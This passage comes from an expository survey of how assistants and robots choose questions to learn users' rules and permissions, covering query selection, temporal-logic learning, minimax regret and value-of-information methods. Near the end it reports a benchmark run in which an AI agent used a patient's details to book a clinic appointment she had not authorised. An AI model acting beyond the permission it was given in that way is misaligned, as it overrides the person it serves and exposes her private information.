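All of these methods, except those that ask for general rules, rely on users to judge only the details they are shown. In sudoku this is easy, because two fives in the same row are wrong whatever the other cells contain. Tsouros and colleagues state that small queries are generally easier to answer than large ones, but they assume correct answers in their experiments, so the experiments cannot test this. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) describes research on interactive acquisition as focused on the number of queries and the forms they can take, though it also mentions a study of queries that the user cannot answer.

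Incomplete descriptions of what people do are harder to judge. In Question 4, the user learns only that an employer is asking. She should say yes, because this alone breaks neither of her rules. But she may picture the usual situation, in which an employer checks up on someone who never agreed to it, and say no. The assistant would then conclude that she objects to every message to an employer. It would never discover this mistake, because each later case must satisfy the rules it has learned and so cannot involve an employer.

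She might also imagine a detail that excuses the message. If she pictured an emergency in question 3 and said yes, the assistant would delete her real prohibition. It would then wrongly conclude that she rejected question 2 because nobody may have a minor's location without the minor's agreement. Repeating the question may not correct these errors, because she will probably picture the same situation again.

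The assistant could instead ask, "Is this already unacceptable, whatever the other details are?" But to answer no, the user has to think of details that would make it acceptable, and the definition of a partial query was meant to spare her that work. She might also answer that it depends on whether there is an emergency. QuAcq cannot use this answer, although it mentions a feature that probably belongs in one of her rules.

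In the location example, the assistant can avoid incomplete cases. Each feature can only count against sending the message, so instead of leaving a feature out, the assistant can give it its harmless value. Question 4 then becomes a complete case in which an employer asks by day, in an emergency, which district an adult is in, and the adult has agreed. If the user's rules have the assumed form, her verdict on this case is the correct answer to question 4. But if an ambulance is on its way, the district is not a harmless substitute for the exact address. In a timetable, no slot is harmless for every exam, so the system must either leave some exams out of the question or risk needing exponentially many questions.

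## Choosing the next case and deciding when to stop

So far the home assistant has followed fixed routines, such as removing one feature of a case at a time. If it keeps a list of the remaining candidate rules, it can also compare several cases before asking the user about one. For each case, it counts how many of these rules would accept it and how many would reject it. These two numbers show how much it could learn from the user's verdict.

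Suppose again that the user holds exactly one prohibition, and that she has rejected the message telling an employer at night where her sister is, without the sister's agreement. Seven candidates remain, each naming one or more of the features employer, no agreement and night. The assistant could now ask about any of these cases, in which no other feature is present:

| Features present | Candidates that reject | Candidates that accept | Information in the answer |
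|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, no agreement, night | 7 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Employer, no agreement | 3 | 4 | 0.99 bits |
| Employer | 1 | 6 | 0.59 bits |
| None | 0 | 7 | 0 bits |

Asking about the first or last case rules out none of the seven candidate rules, because they all give the same verdict on it. Asking about the second case rules out at least three candidates whatever the user answers, and two more questions are then always enough to find her rule. An assistant that asked about each single feature first and then about the pairs might need six questions in total.

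Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses the strategy of always asking about the case that splits the candidates most evenly. Let h(x) be +1 if candidate h accepts case x and −1 if it rejects it. The system asks about the case that minimises

| Σ h(x) |, summed over every h in the version space.

For the four cases in the table, this quantity is 7, 1, 5 and 7.

The last column of the table measures the same thing in bits. If all candidates are equally likely and a share p of them would accept the case, the answer carries

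−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, which is greatest when p is one half. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use this idea in software that infers a data transformation from a few examples. They show that the question with the greatest information gain is the one whose answer the system knows least about.

Other program-learning systems use different measures. According to *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), SampleSy and SmartLabel pick the question that removes the most programs even if the user gives the least informative answer, while another system picks the input that distinguishes the most pairs of programs. In the location example, the second case in the table distinguishes 12 of the 21 pairs of candidates, and the third distinguishes only 6. If the answers are yes or no and the candidates are equally likely, all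 these measures lead to the same choice, because each improves as the split becomes more even.

An even split is not always available, as with the user who rejects exactly one of the 64 cases. Nowak identifies conditions under which clever selection does help. Suppose that the user allows messages until some time in the evening, and that her cut-off is one of the 16 quarter-hours from 8.15 to midnight. Every candidate accepts a message at 8 and rejects one at midnight. As the assistant considers later and later messages, the candidates change their verdict one at a time, so at some point half accept and half reject. Four questions find the cut-off. For any list with this gradual structure, however complicated the cases, Nowak proves that the strategy needs at most

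log N / log 1.5

questions, rounded up, where N is the number of candidates. That is about 1.7 times the minimum from the counting argument.

The case that splits the candidate rules most evenly now may still lead to worse questions later. Finding the best complete plan of questions is NP-complete, so no known method is always efficient. Even choosing just the next question can take too long, because the system has to compare every candidate's verdict on every case. Tiwari and colleagues therefore use a sample of the candidates and a small set of promising cases.

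Another shortcut is to take two candidates and construct a distinguishing case, one on which they give different verdicts. Whatever the user answers, at least one of the two is wrong. The system still has to present the case in a form she can judge, and Angluin points out that this can be hard. A program that learns to recognise tumours may be able to choose which features to ask about but not to produce a realistic X-ray that has them. If a description in words is enough, a language model can now write it.

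### Learning rules about sequences of events

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build their questions from pairs of candidates. Their system learns rules in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and in what order. A case is a trace, a finite sequence of moments with the events that occur at each. The rules combine "and", "or", "not" and "if" with four operators:

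| Operator | When it holds |
|---|---|
| next p | There is a next moment, and p holds then |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| always p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |

For example, "no answer until agreement" means that the sister must agree at some point, and that the assistant must not answer her employer until she has agreed.

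The system learns such a rule as follows:

1. The user judges a few initial traces, of which there were ten in the main experiments.
2. The system lists the formulas up to a certain length that agree with her verdicts, and adopts one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks another formula from the list as a rival.
4. It looks for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival give different verdicts. If none exists, the two are equivalent, and it deletes the rival without asking anything.
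5. If it finds one, it asks the user whether the trace is acceptable and deletes every formula that disagrees with her answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until no trace can separate the hypothesis from any formula left on the list.

To find a trace in step 4, the system first looks through a collection of short ones. If none works, it builds one moment by moment, keeping track of what each formula still requires. Suppose it compares "no answer until agreement" with "eventually agreement", and in the first moment the assistant answers the employer. The first rule is now broken, whatever happens next, but the second can still be met. If the sister agrees in the second moment, the second rule is satisfied, so the trace "answer, then agreement" separates the two rules. The search tries shorter traces before longer ones, so the user never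 has to read a longer trace than the comparison requires.

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. In temporal logic, the rule is

always (if pickup, then next (no pickup until delivery)).

A program that knows the rule plays the user. It first accepts a trace with a pickup and then a delivery, and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. The system asks whether something required is missing, and the simulated user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This reply becomes a partial requirement, "always (if pickup, then eventually delivery)", and the system first searches the formulas consistent with it.

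At one point, the hypothesis requires only that a delivery come after each pickup, while the rival is the correct rule. The system asks about a trace with two pickups followed by a delivery. The hypothesis accepts this trace because the delivery comes after both pickups, but the rival rejects it because the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The simulated user also rejects it, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The system finishes after 16 questions, including the two initial ones, compared with 20 without the hint.

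The full experiments covered 36 rules, again with a simulated teacher. Twenty concerned arbitrary sequences of three events, and the other sixteen concerned what an agent can do in four small simulated worlds, including an office with coffee and mail and a town with a taxi. When the system compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a rule equivalent to the target in every run. It needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten initial traces for arbitrary sequences, and 2.5 for the simulated worlds.

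For the longest rules, the system generated up to 5.1 million formulas and asked an average of 20.9 questions, including the initial ten. Twenty-one answers can distinguish only about two million candidates, but many of the formulas are different wordings of the same rule, which the questions don't have to separate. The minimum from the counting argument also applies to the hardest rule on a list, so easier rules may take fewer questions.

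The choice of rival made little difference to the number of questions. On arbitrary sequences, the system asked an average of 15.7 questions when it preferred rivals whose traces split the remaining formulas evenly, and 16.2 when it took the shortest rivals first. A trace that separates two formulas probably separates many others, so even a rival chosen without considering the split removes a large part of the remaining formulas. In the worst case, though, each answer removes only one group of equivalent formulas.

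Hints helped only when the system relied on them enough for wrong ones to mislead it. If it searched only the kinds of formula that a correct hint suggested, the average number of questions fell from 16.2 to 14.6 on arbitrary sequences and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the simulated worlds. With the same restriction, a wrong hint reduced successful runs from 100 out of 100 to 74 on arbitrary sequences and from 80 out of 80 to 43 in the simulated worlds. If the system used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, wrong hints never prevented it from finding the rule, but correct ones saved almost no questions.

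These results show that few questions are enough when every answer is correct and the rule is on the list. The teacher was a program, so they don't show whether people could judge the traces or give useful hints. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users to future work. They also set the maximum formula length just above that of the target. Allowing one more step in length raised the number of formulas to 31.4 million in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

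### A robot that asks about the table it has set

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) had already tested a related method with people. The robot learned from demonstrations and from verdicts on its attempts. The method also used temporal logic, but it gave each candidate a probability instead of deleting the ones that disagreed with an answer. When a user was available to judge, the robot carried out the task in the way whose acceptability was most uncertain and asked for a verdict. This way of choosing questions is called uncertainty sampling.

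After each verdict, the robot updates the probability of every candidate rule φ by

P(φ | verdicts) ∝ P(φ) · P(verdict 1 | φ) · P(verdict 2 | φ) · …

If the user accepts an execution that meets all N of a candidate's conditions, the robot multiplies the candidate's weight by 2^N. If the accepted execution breaks the candidate, the robot multiplies the weight by a very small number. Strict rules gain more than lenient ones from an accepted execution that satisfies both, because an execution is less likely to meet many conditions by chance. When the user rejects an execution that two candidates both forbid, the candidate with fewer conditions gains weight relative to the other.

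Shah and colleagues give an example with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Under the first candidate, the robot must never place the fork, must place the bowl at some point, and must place the plate before the bowl. The second candidate leaves out the condition about the plate. The robot gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.7. To predict whether the user will accept an execution, it adds up the probabilities of the candidates that accept it:

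- plate, then bowl: 0.3 + 0.7 = 1
- bowl only: 0.7
- anything with the fork: 0

The robot places only the bowl, because 0.7 is closest to one half. If the user accepts this, she doesn't require the plate. If she rejects it, the first candidate is almost certainly right. When all candidates are equally likely, this method splits them as evenly as possible.

A robot that only watches demonstrations could draw the wrong conclusion here. Suppose the user doesn't require the plate but happens to place it before the bowl every time. The first candidate has three conditions and the second has two, so each demonstration doubles the odds of the first candidate. After five demonstrations, its probability rises from 30 to 93 per cent, although both candidates allow everything she did. One question about the bowl alone would correct the mistake.

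Simulations showed the same pattern. Shah and colleagues compared three methods on tasks in which a robot had to visit certain places and avoid others. One method started with two demonstrations and chose its questions by uncertainty, another started with the same two but used random actions, and the third used only demonstrations. All three used the same total number of executions, and the researchers did 200 runs for each number of questions from one to six. They measured the similarity between a learned rule and the true one as the number of conditions the two shared, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. Uncertainty sampling gave the highest similarity, and its lead grew with the number of executions. Using only demonstrations gave about the same confidence as uncertainty sampling but lower accuracy, and the researchers suggest that repeated identical demonstrations may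 have caused this.

In the study with people, 27 participants taught a robot to set a dinner table, 15 in person and 12 remotely. Each gave two demonstrations, judged three executions that the robot had chosen, and then watched it perform the task three more times. The robot never set the table incorrectly in these final attempts. The similarity between its beliefs and the true rule averaged 0.86, with a median of 0.83. The median was 0.87 for the task in which all five objects belonged on the table and 0.78 for the one in which the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was prohibited, though only six people taught the second task.

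The perfect record is weaker evidence of learning than the similarity scores, since a robot can set a table correctly after learning rules that are too strict. For example, a robot that has wrongly learned that an optional fork is required will always put it out, and the table will still be correct. The study also had no group whose robot asked random questions or none, so the evidence that choosing questions carefully helps comes from the simulations. Because the researchers told participants which task to teach, the study tested whether people could pass on a rule they had been given, which is easier than finding out what they themselves would accept.

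### When no distinguishing case is left

Roy and Huang's system stops when no trace can distinguish its hypothesis from any other remaining formula. If the answers are correct and the list includes the target, the system never deletes the target, because it deletes only formulas that contradict an answer. The final hypothesis is then equivalent to the target, because it is equivalent to every remaining formula. SampleSy and SmartLabel also continue until all the remaining programs give the same answer to every possible question.

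To stop in this way, the system has to search thoroughly for disagreements. Roy and Huang also tried a quicker search, in which the system compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. On arbitrary sequences, it found the target in only 64 of 100 runs when it started with the rivals most similar to the hypothesis. These were often the same rule in different words, so the system stopped even though a question could have ruled out other rivals. When it preferred even splits, it succeeded in all 100 runs, but in the simulated worlds even this version succeeded in only 64 of 80. The thorough search asked at most 2.4 more questions on average on arbitrary sequences and 3.8 more in the simulated worlds. Most of the extra work is computation, which users don't have to do.

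Whether two rules disagree depends on what can happen. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and eventually deliver them" accept the same possible traces, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so the system can stop without choosing between them. But if someone later changed the world so that a passenger could arrive without the taxi, the two rules would differ, and the old answers would not show which was right. An assistant would have the same problem if employers could make requests only during the day while it was learning the rules, and a later software update let them make requests at night.

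Many systems cannot search every case, so they use rougher signs to decide when to stop. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes systems that stop when their accuracy on a separate set of cases no longer improves much, when their predictions become stable, or when they use up their budget. Stable predictions can mean that the system has learned the rules, but they can also mean that it has stopped asking useful questions, as happened with the three-rival rule. A system may also stop early once the remaining disagreements cannot affect the decision it has to make.

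An assistant can also start working before it has found the right rule and learn from the user's complaints. In a version Angluin describes, the system gives each case the majority verdict of the remaining candidate rules, so each correction eliminates at least half of them. With 63 single prohibitions, five corrections are enough. If the user rejects exactly one of the 64 cases, the assistant sends every message until it sends the one the user rejects, and a single complaint replaces up to 63 questions.

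However, users can complain about a message only after the assistant has sent it, which may be too late if the message revealed a minor's address. Users are also more likely to notice a message that should not have been sent than one that the assistant wrongly withheld, so mistakes in withholding messages could last much longer.

### Fifty-nine correct verdicts in a row

Instead of searching for disagreements, the assistant can put its final rules through a single random test of the kind that Angluin proposed. Rules that are wrong on 5 per cent of cases or more get n independent cases right with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. To reduce this to 5 per cent, the assistant needs

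0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

If the user's verdicts match the rules on all 59 cases, the assistant can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Fifty-eight cases are just too few (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051). Factories use the same calculation to decide how many items to inspect. Quality Digest calls it the success run theorem and notes that 22 items without a failure are enough for 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

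The 95 per cent confidence level means that rules that are wrong at least 5 per cent of the time would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that rules which have passed are good also depends on how plausible they were beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. Angluin's formula gave 74 cases at the same levels mainly because it keeps part of the allowed 5 per cent risk of passing bad rules for later tests.

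The error rate applies to the distribution from which the 59 cases came. If the assistant draws them at random from the household's actual requests, the error rate applies to those requests, as long as they don't change. Drawing evenly from all 64 combinations of features instead gives an error rate for an even mixture, which may be very different from the requests in a normal week. With only 64 combinations, the user could judge every one by answering five more questions than the test requires.

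The assistant cannot count the questions it asked while learning toward the 59 cases. It chose those questions because the candidates disagreed about them, and it chose the final rules to fit the answers. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) describes this as a key challenge in active learning, because examples the learner chooses are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the usual guarantees don't apply. The 59 cases must therefore be fresh, and the assistant must fix its rules before drawing them. If one verdict contradicts the rules, the assistant can use that case to revise them, but it then needs another 59 fresh cases. If it decides in advance to tolerate one contradiction, it needs 93 cases instead.

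Roy and Huang tried random tests on the runs in which their three-rival rule had stopped too early. On arbitrary sequences, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong rules that went undetected disagreed with the target on at most 0.2 per cent of random executions. A rule with a 0.2 per cent error rate would pass a 59-case test about 89 per cent of the time, and supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent would take about 1,500 correct verdicts.

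The user may not have to judge every random case. *Adaptive Submodularity* also describes pool-based active learning, in which the system first collects random cases without asking about them. It then asks only about those on which the remaining candidates disagree, since it can work out the other verdicts. If the assistant considers 63 single prohibitions, it needs a pool of 140 past requests for the same levels of error and confidence. A candidate with an error rate of 5 per cent or more would fit all 140 with a probability of at most 0.95¹⁴⁰, and 63 times this is below 5 per cent. The pool has to be larger than 59 because the assistant chooses its rule to fit these same requests, but the user may have to judge only a handful of them.

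This saving depends on the user's rule being on the list. If she treats Tuesday and Saturday nights differently and the assistant has no feature for the day, all the candidates may give the same wrong verdict on a Saturday request, and the assistant would fill it in without asking her. A test on 59 fresh requests doesn't depend on the form of her rules, so it can reveal this kind of mistake, as long as the assistant shows her the day and such requests come up often enough.

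## Asking only what the decision needs

In the methods described so far, the system keeps asking until it knows the user's rules or has good evidence that it does. A system with a single task can often stop much sooner, because it needs only one plan that the user would accept, or proof that she would accept none.

In the example where an employer asks at night where the user's sister is, seven prohibitions are still possible after the user rejects the proposed message. The assistant could get the sister's agreement first, so it asks whether the message would then be acceptable. If the user says yes, four candidates remain. Finding the right one would take two more questions, but all four allow the message if the sister agrees, so the assistant can go ahead without asking them.

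*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) generalizes this idea. Each possible decision has a decision region, the set of candidates under which that decision would be right. The system stops asking once a single region contains all the remaining candidates. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) describes a method for choosing the questions and proves a limit on how far the expected amount of questioning can exceed the minimum. The limit is looser when the regions are large and overlap a lot.

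### Side effects that the user has not mentioned

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that might change things its user cares about while carrying out a task. They divide the features of the robot's surroundings into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user permits the change. The robot therefore asks the user questions of the form "May I change this?"

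In their example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and would leave it dirty. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some of them also require it to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot could ask about every object in the building, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as unbearably tedious for the user. Their algorithm, DomPolicies, first works out which features could matter:

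1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that the user would permit everything. Here, that plan crosses the carpet.
2. It adds the unknown features that this plan changes to a list of relevant features.
3. It supposes that the user refuses some combination of the features on the list, finds the best plan that is left, and adds any new features which that plan changes.
4. It repeats step 3 until it has dealt with every combination of refusals and the list has stopped growing.

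The final list contains the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door are left off because no pattern of answers would make it worthwhile to move or open them. The algorithm can skip a combination of refusals if a plan it has already found would still be best. In this example, it skips 11 of 16 combinations. Zhang and colleagues prove that it finds every plan that could turn out to be best, though in the worst case the work doubles with each relevant feature.

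This approach assumes that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others, so in effect each prohibition names a single feature. With thirty unknown features, learning all the rules takes thirty questions, and the robot can ask fewer only by skipping features that can't affect its plan.

The assumption matters for safety too. A user might let the assistant tell a neighbour where her sister is, and might let it lend him the family car, but still object to his driving her sister home. An assistant that combined the two permissions would do something she rejects. It could guard against this by describing the whole plan to her in a membership query.

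### Three ways to get the sister home

Suppose that the user has no such objection, and asks the assistant to get her sister home from the station late at night. It has found three plans, whose value to the user it can put on a common scale:

- **Plan A** is worth 10. The neighbour drives the sister home, so the assistant has to tell him where she is and lend him the car. The user would permit each of these with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other.
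- **Plan B** is worth 8. The sister takes a taxi, which the assistant charges to the user's card. The user would permit this with a probability of 0.8.
- **Plan C** is worth 3. The sister takes the night bus, which needs no permission.

A fourth plan, worth 2, would involve waking the user's father. It can never be the best plan, because the bus is always available, so the assistant has no reason to ask about waking him. The other three permissions are all relevant. After hearing the answers, the assistant carries out the best plan for which it has every permission:

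| What the assistant asks about | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Only the neighbour, or only the car | 3 |
| The neighbour and the car | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 |
| The taxi | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 |
| The taxi, and either the neighbour or the car | 7 |
| All three | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75 |

If the assistant can ask only one question, it should ask about the taxi. A system that chose the question whose answer it could predict least well would instead ask about the neighbour or the car, because each of those questions yields one bit of information and the taxi question yields only 0.72 bits. Given two questions, such a system would use both on plan A and reach 4.75.

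Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore have a language model estimate how much each question would improve the final decision. If V is the expected value of the best action given what the system believes, the value of question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) · V(after that answer) − V(now), summed over the possible answers.

For each possible question, the system estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks the question with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it acts without asking.

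Under this rule, the assistant correctly asks about the taxi first, but it then stops whatever the user answers, because neither of the other questions would raise the expected value by itself. If she refuses the taxi, the assistant chooses the bus, worth 3, although asking about both the neighbour and the car would raise the expected value to 4.75. It would need to ask the second question only after a yes to the first, so it would ask 1.5 questions on average. The extra 1.75 points justify this if the penalty per question is less than about 1.17 points.

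The same thing can happen whenever it takes several answers to change a decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Neither temperature nor dew point alone is much help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. Many other measures of information have diminishing returns, meaning that each observation adds less the more one already has. For these, choosing the best observation at each step achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. Krause and Guestrin prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that the value of information for a decision does not have diminishing returns even in simple models, so the 63 per cent guarantee does not apply.

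Judging questions one at a time still works well in many tasks. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its failures came when the penalty for asking was high. In one set of games with the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while a system that asked nothing scored 0. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers, because with accurate estimates, asking should not have lowered the score on average.

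Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues use a similar rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). In a simulated kitchen, their assistant had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, their assistant also asked fewer questions beforehand when users could correct its answers afterwards. They call their estimate of a question's value "tractable but myopic" because it looks only one question ahead. Language models played the users in both tasks.

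### Minimax regret and bound queries

The figures for the journey home depend on the probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and an assistant may have no good basis for such numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without them. Their system knows what its actions will do, but for each result it knows only a range within which the user's valuation lies. The regret of a plan is the amount by which the best plan would have beaten it, given what the user really wants. The maximum regret of plan f is

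MR(f) = max over r, max over g, of [V(g, r) − V(f, r)],

where r is any set of valuations within the ranges and g is any other plan. The system chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. If this is δ, no other plan could have done better by more than δ, whatever the user's true valuations are.

A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, chooses the plan with the best guaranteed value. Regan and Boutilier find it too conservative. Unlike regret, it counts a bad outcome against a plan even if every other plan would have done just as badly.

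To narrow the ranges, the system asks bound queries such as "Is this worth at least b?", with b in the middle of the current range so that each answer halves it. Since people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, the system can ask for a choice instead. If the best way home is worth 10 and the worst 0, it can replace "Is the taxi worth at least 6?" with a choice between the taxi for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best way home and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. A bound query, unlike a membership query, is about how good an outcome is, so a yes doesn't mean the outcome is acceptable.

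The system chooses its next question by looking at two plans, the one it currently favours and the one that would beat it by most in the worst case. For each valuation, it multiplies the width of the range of possible values by how much either plan depends on that valuation, then asks about the valuation with the largest product. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown valuations each, this brought the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty remained. A system that always asked about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6 per cent, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based system asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 valuations.

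Zhang and colleagues apply minimax regret to permissions. Their robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. For a set of features Q, the maximum regret is

MR(Q) = max over p of [V(p) − V(best plan allowed if the user permits only Q ∩ N(p))].

Here N(p) is the set of permissions that plan p needs, and p can be any plan on the DomPolicies list that needs at most k permissions. The formula is for the least convenient user, who permits exactly what p needs.

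Suppose the assistant may ask about two permissions on the night of the journey. If it asks about the neighbour and the car, the worst case is a user who would have permitted only the taxi, and the regret is 8 − 3 = 5. If it asks about the taxi and the car, the worst case is a user who would have permitted everything for plan A but not the taxi, and the regret is 10 − 3 = 7. Minimax regret therefore favours asking about the neighbour and the car, although that pair has an expected value of 4.75 and the other has 7. This is a poor choice if the probabilities are right, but it is easier to defend if they were made up.

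Comparing every possible set of questions soon becomes slow. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with one set, finds the plan that causes its maximum regret, and puts the features changed by that plan into a pool. It repeats this with sets drawn from the pool until the pool stops growing. They prove that the best set found by that point is the best overall. They tested the algorithm in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. It always matched an exhaustive search where they could run one. A quicker method, which adds the features of one promising plan at a time, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four and all ten were relevant.

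A bad choice of questions wastes the user's time or leads to a worse plan, but it doesn't make the robot unsafe. The robot still carries out only plans it has permission for, provided that the list of features includes everything the user would mind.

### Finding a safe plan or showing that none exists

Sometimes the robot starts without a plan that is known to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the average number of questions needed to find one or show that none exists.

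Suppose the buses have stopped and the taxi firm is closed. Either the neighbour or a colleague could fetch the sister, but he would need the family car, and the assistant would have to tell him where she is. The probability that the user would lend the car is 0.5, and the probability that she would let the assistant tell the driver is 0.6 for each man. If the assistant asks about the car first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both drivers. If it always asks next for the permission she is most likely to give, it starts with the neighbour and needs 2.24 questions on average.

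To find such questions, the algorithm makes two lists. One contains the permissions that each plan needs, here {car, neighbour} and {car, colleague}. The other contains the smallest sets of refusals that would block every plan, here {car} and {neighbour, colleague}. A safe plan exists once the user has permitted something in every blocking set, and none exists once she has refused something in every plan. The algorithm scores each permission by its expected progress towards both results:

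score = P(yes) × share of blocking sets that contain it + P(no) × share of plans that contain it.

The car scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each driver scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. This rule also scores questions one at a time, but it counts partial progress, so a permission can still have value when a plan needs another one as well.

The score can mislead when a safe plan is unlikely. If there is a 0.9 probability that the user would lend the car but only a 0.1 probability that they would let the assistant tell each driver, the car still scores highest, and the search takes 2.71 questions on average. A second version of the rule also estimates how likely it is that any safe plan exists. It asks about the drivers first and takes 2.09 questions on average.

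In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both versions asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either version needed. Zhang and colleagues have no proof of how far their rules can fall short of the best strategy, because the robot doesn't know in advance which of the two results it will reach.

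### When the plan changes

If the user permits the taxi and the assistant books it, the assistant knows her answer for only one of the three permissions, so four of the eight possible combinations of answers remain. If the taxi doesn't turn up, the assistant still can't send the neighbour without asking her, and by then she may be asleep. It could have asked about him in advance, but on most nights it wouldn't have needed the answer. An assistant that expects many similar tasks has more reason to learn the full rules.

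A permission can also be narrower than the system takes it to be. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that arrange care for patients, includes a run in which Claude Opus 5 asked a patient for permission to contact her primary care office, and she agreed. The agent later used her details to book an evaluation with a wheelchair clinic without her authorisation. Similarly, a user who approves a taxi tonight may not be approving one next week. Zhang and colleagues' division into free and locked features does not represent such limits unless the designers add them.

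An assistant can avoid some questions by first looking for a plan that its existing permissions already cover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing adequate plans this way before choosing one. Otherwise, a system may request only the permissions its plan needs but still ask for more than another plan would have required.

If no plan fits, the assistant has to notice that a permission is missing and ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan, but without constant interruptions. Current models are less reliable when permission is missing than when they already have it. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports a small experiment with 20 cases and models from five families. Accuracy was about 90 per cent when permission was present, but when it was absent, accuracy fell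 to 80 per cent under lenient scoring and 65 per cent under strict scoring.

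## Asking about cases in ordinary language

The home assistant's six features don't include the day of the week, so until now the assistant could not ask about it. A language model can put any detail into a case. For example, it can describe the sister's employer asking where she is on a Saturday night because he wants her to cover a shift, and it can use an answer such as "not on her day off". The designers no longer have to list the features or the candidate rules in advance.

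Without a list of candidates, however, the system has no version space and cannot count how many candidates an answer would remove. It relies instead on the model's judgement of which question is informative. It also cannot prove that no distinguishing case is left. The test on 59 fresh cases still works because it doesn't depend on the form of the rules.

### Edge cases, yes-or-no questions and open questions

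Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their approach generative active task elicitation. A language model, here GPT-4, reads the conversation so far and writes the question that it expects to reveal the most. They tried three kinds of question, which in a task about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread looked like this:

- **Edge cases:** Is it ethical to steal the bread from a large corporation to feed your family?
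- **Yes-or-no questions:** Is it ethical if you could afford the bread but the store is closed?
- **Open questions:** How do hunger and poverty affect whether stealing bread is ethical?

An edge case is meant to be a complete case, so asking about one is a membership query. The yes-or-no questions are closer to partial queries, because they mention one or two circumstances and leave participants to imagine the rest. One participant answered no to the question about the closed store because the theft would damage the store, although the question had not mentioned damage. Participants could answer in their own words, so the model at least learned what this participant had imagined.

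The experiments had 388 participants, each of whom used one method on one task. Besides the bread task, there was one about which online articles a person would like to read and one about which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Participants answered questions for up to five minutes and then gave verdicts on a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each conversation and estimated the probability p that the participant would say yes to each new case. Its score on a case was

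p(correct) = p if the participant said yes, and 1 − p if the participant said no.

At each minute, Li and colleagues measured how far this score was above the model's score with no information. They then took the area under the curve, so a method did better if it learned early.

For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups judged existing articles, which the system picked either at random or in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles.

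| Task | Participants | Compared with no information | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 183 | All three kinds of question helped | Open questions did especially well against judging existing articles |
| Stealing bread | 121 | All three kinds helped | No significant advantage over a written paragraph |
| Email addresses | 84 | Only edge cases helped significantly | Significant advantage over a written paragraph |

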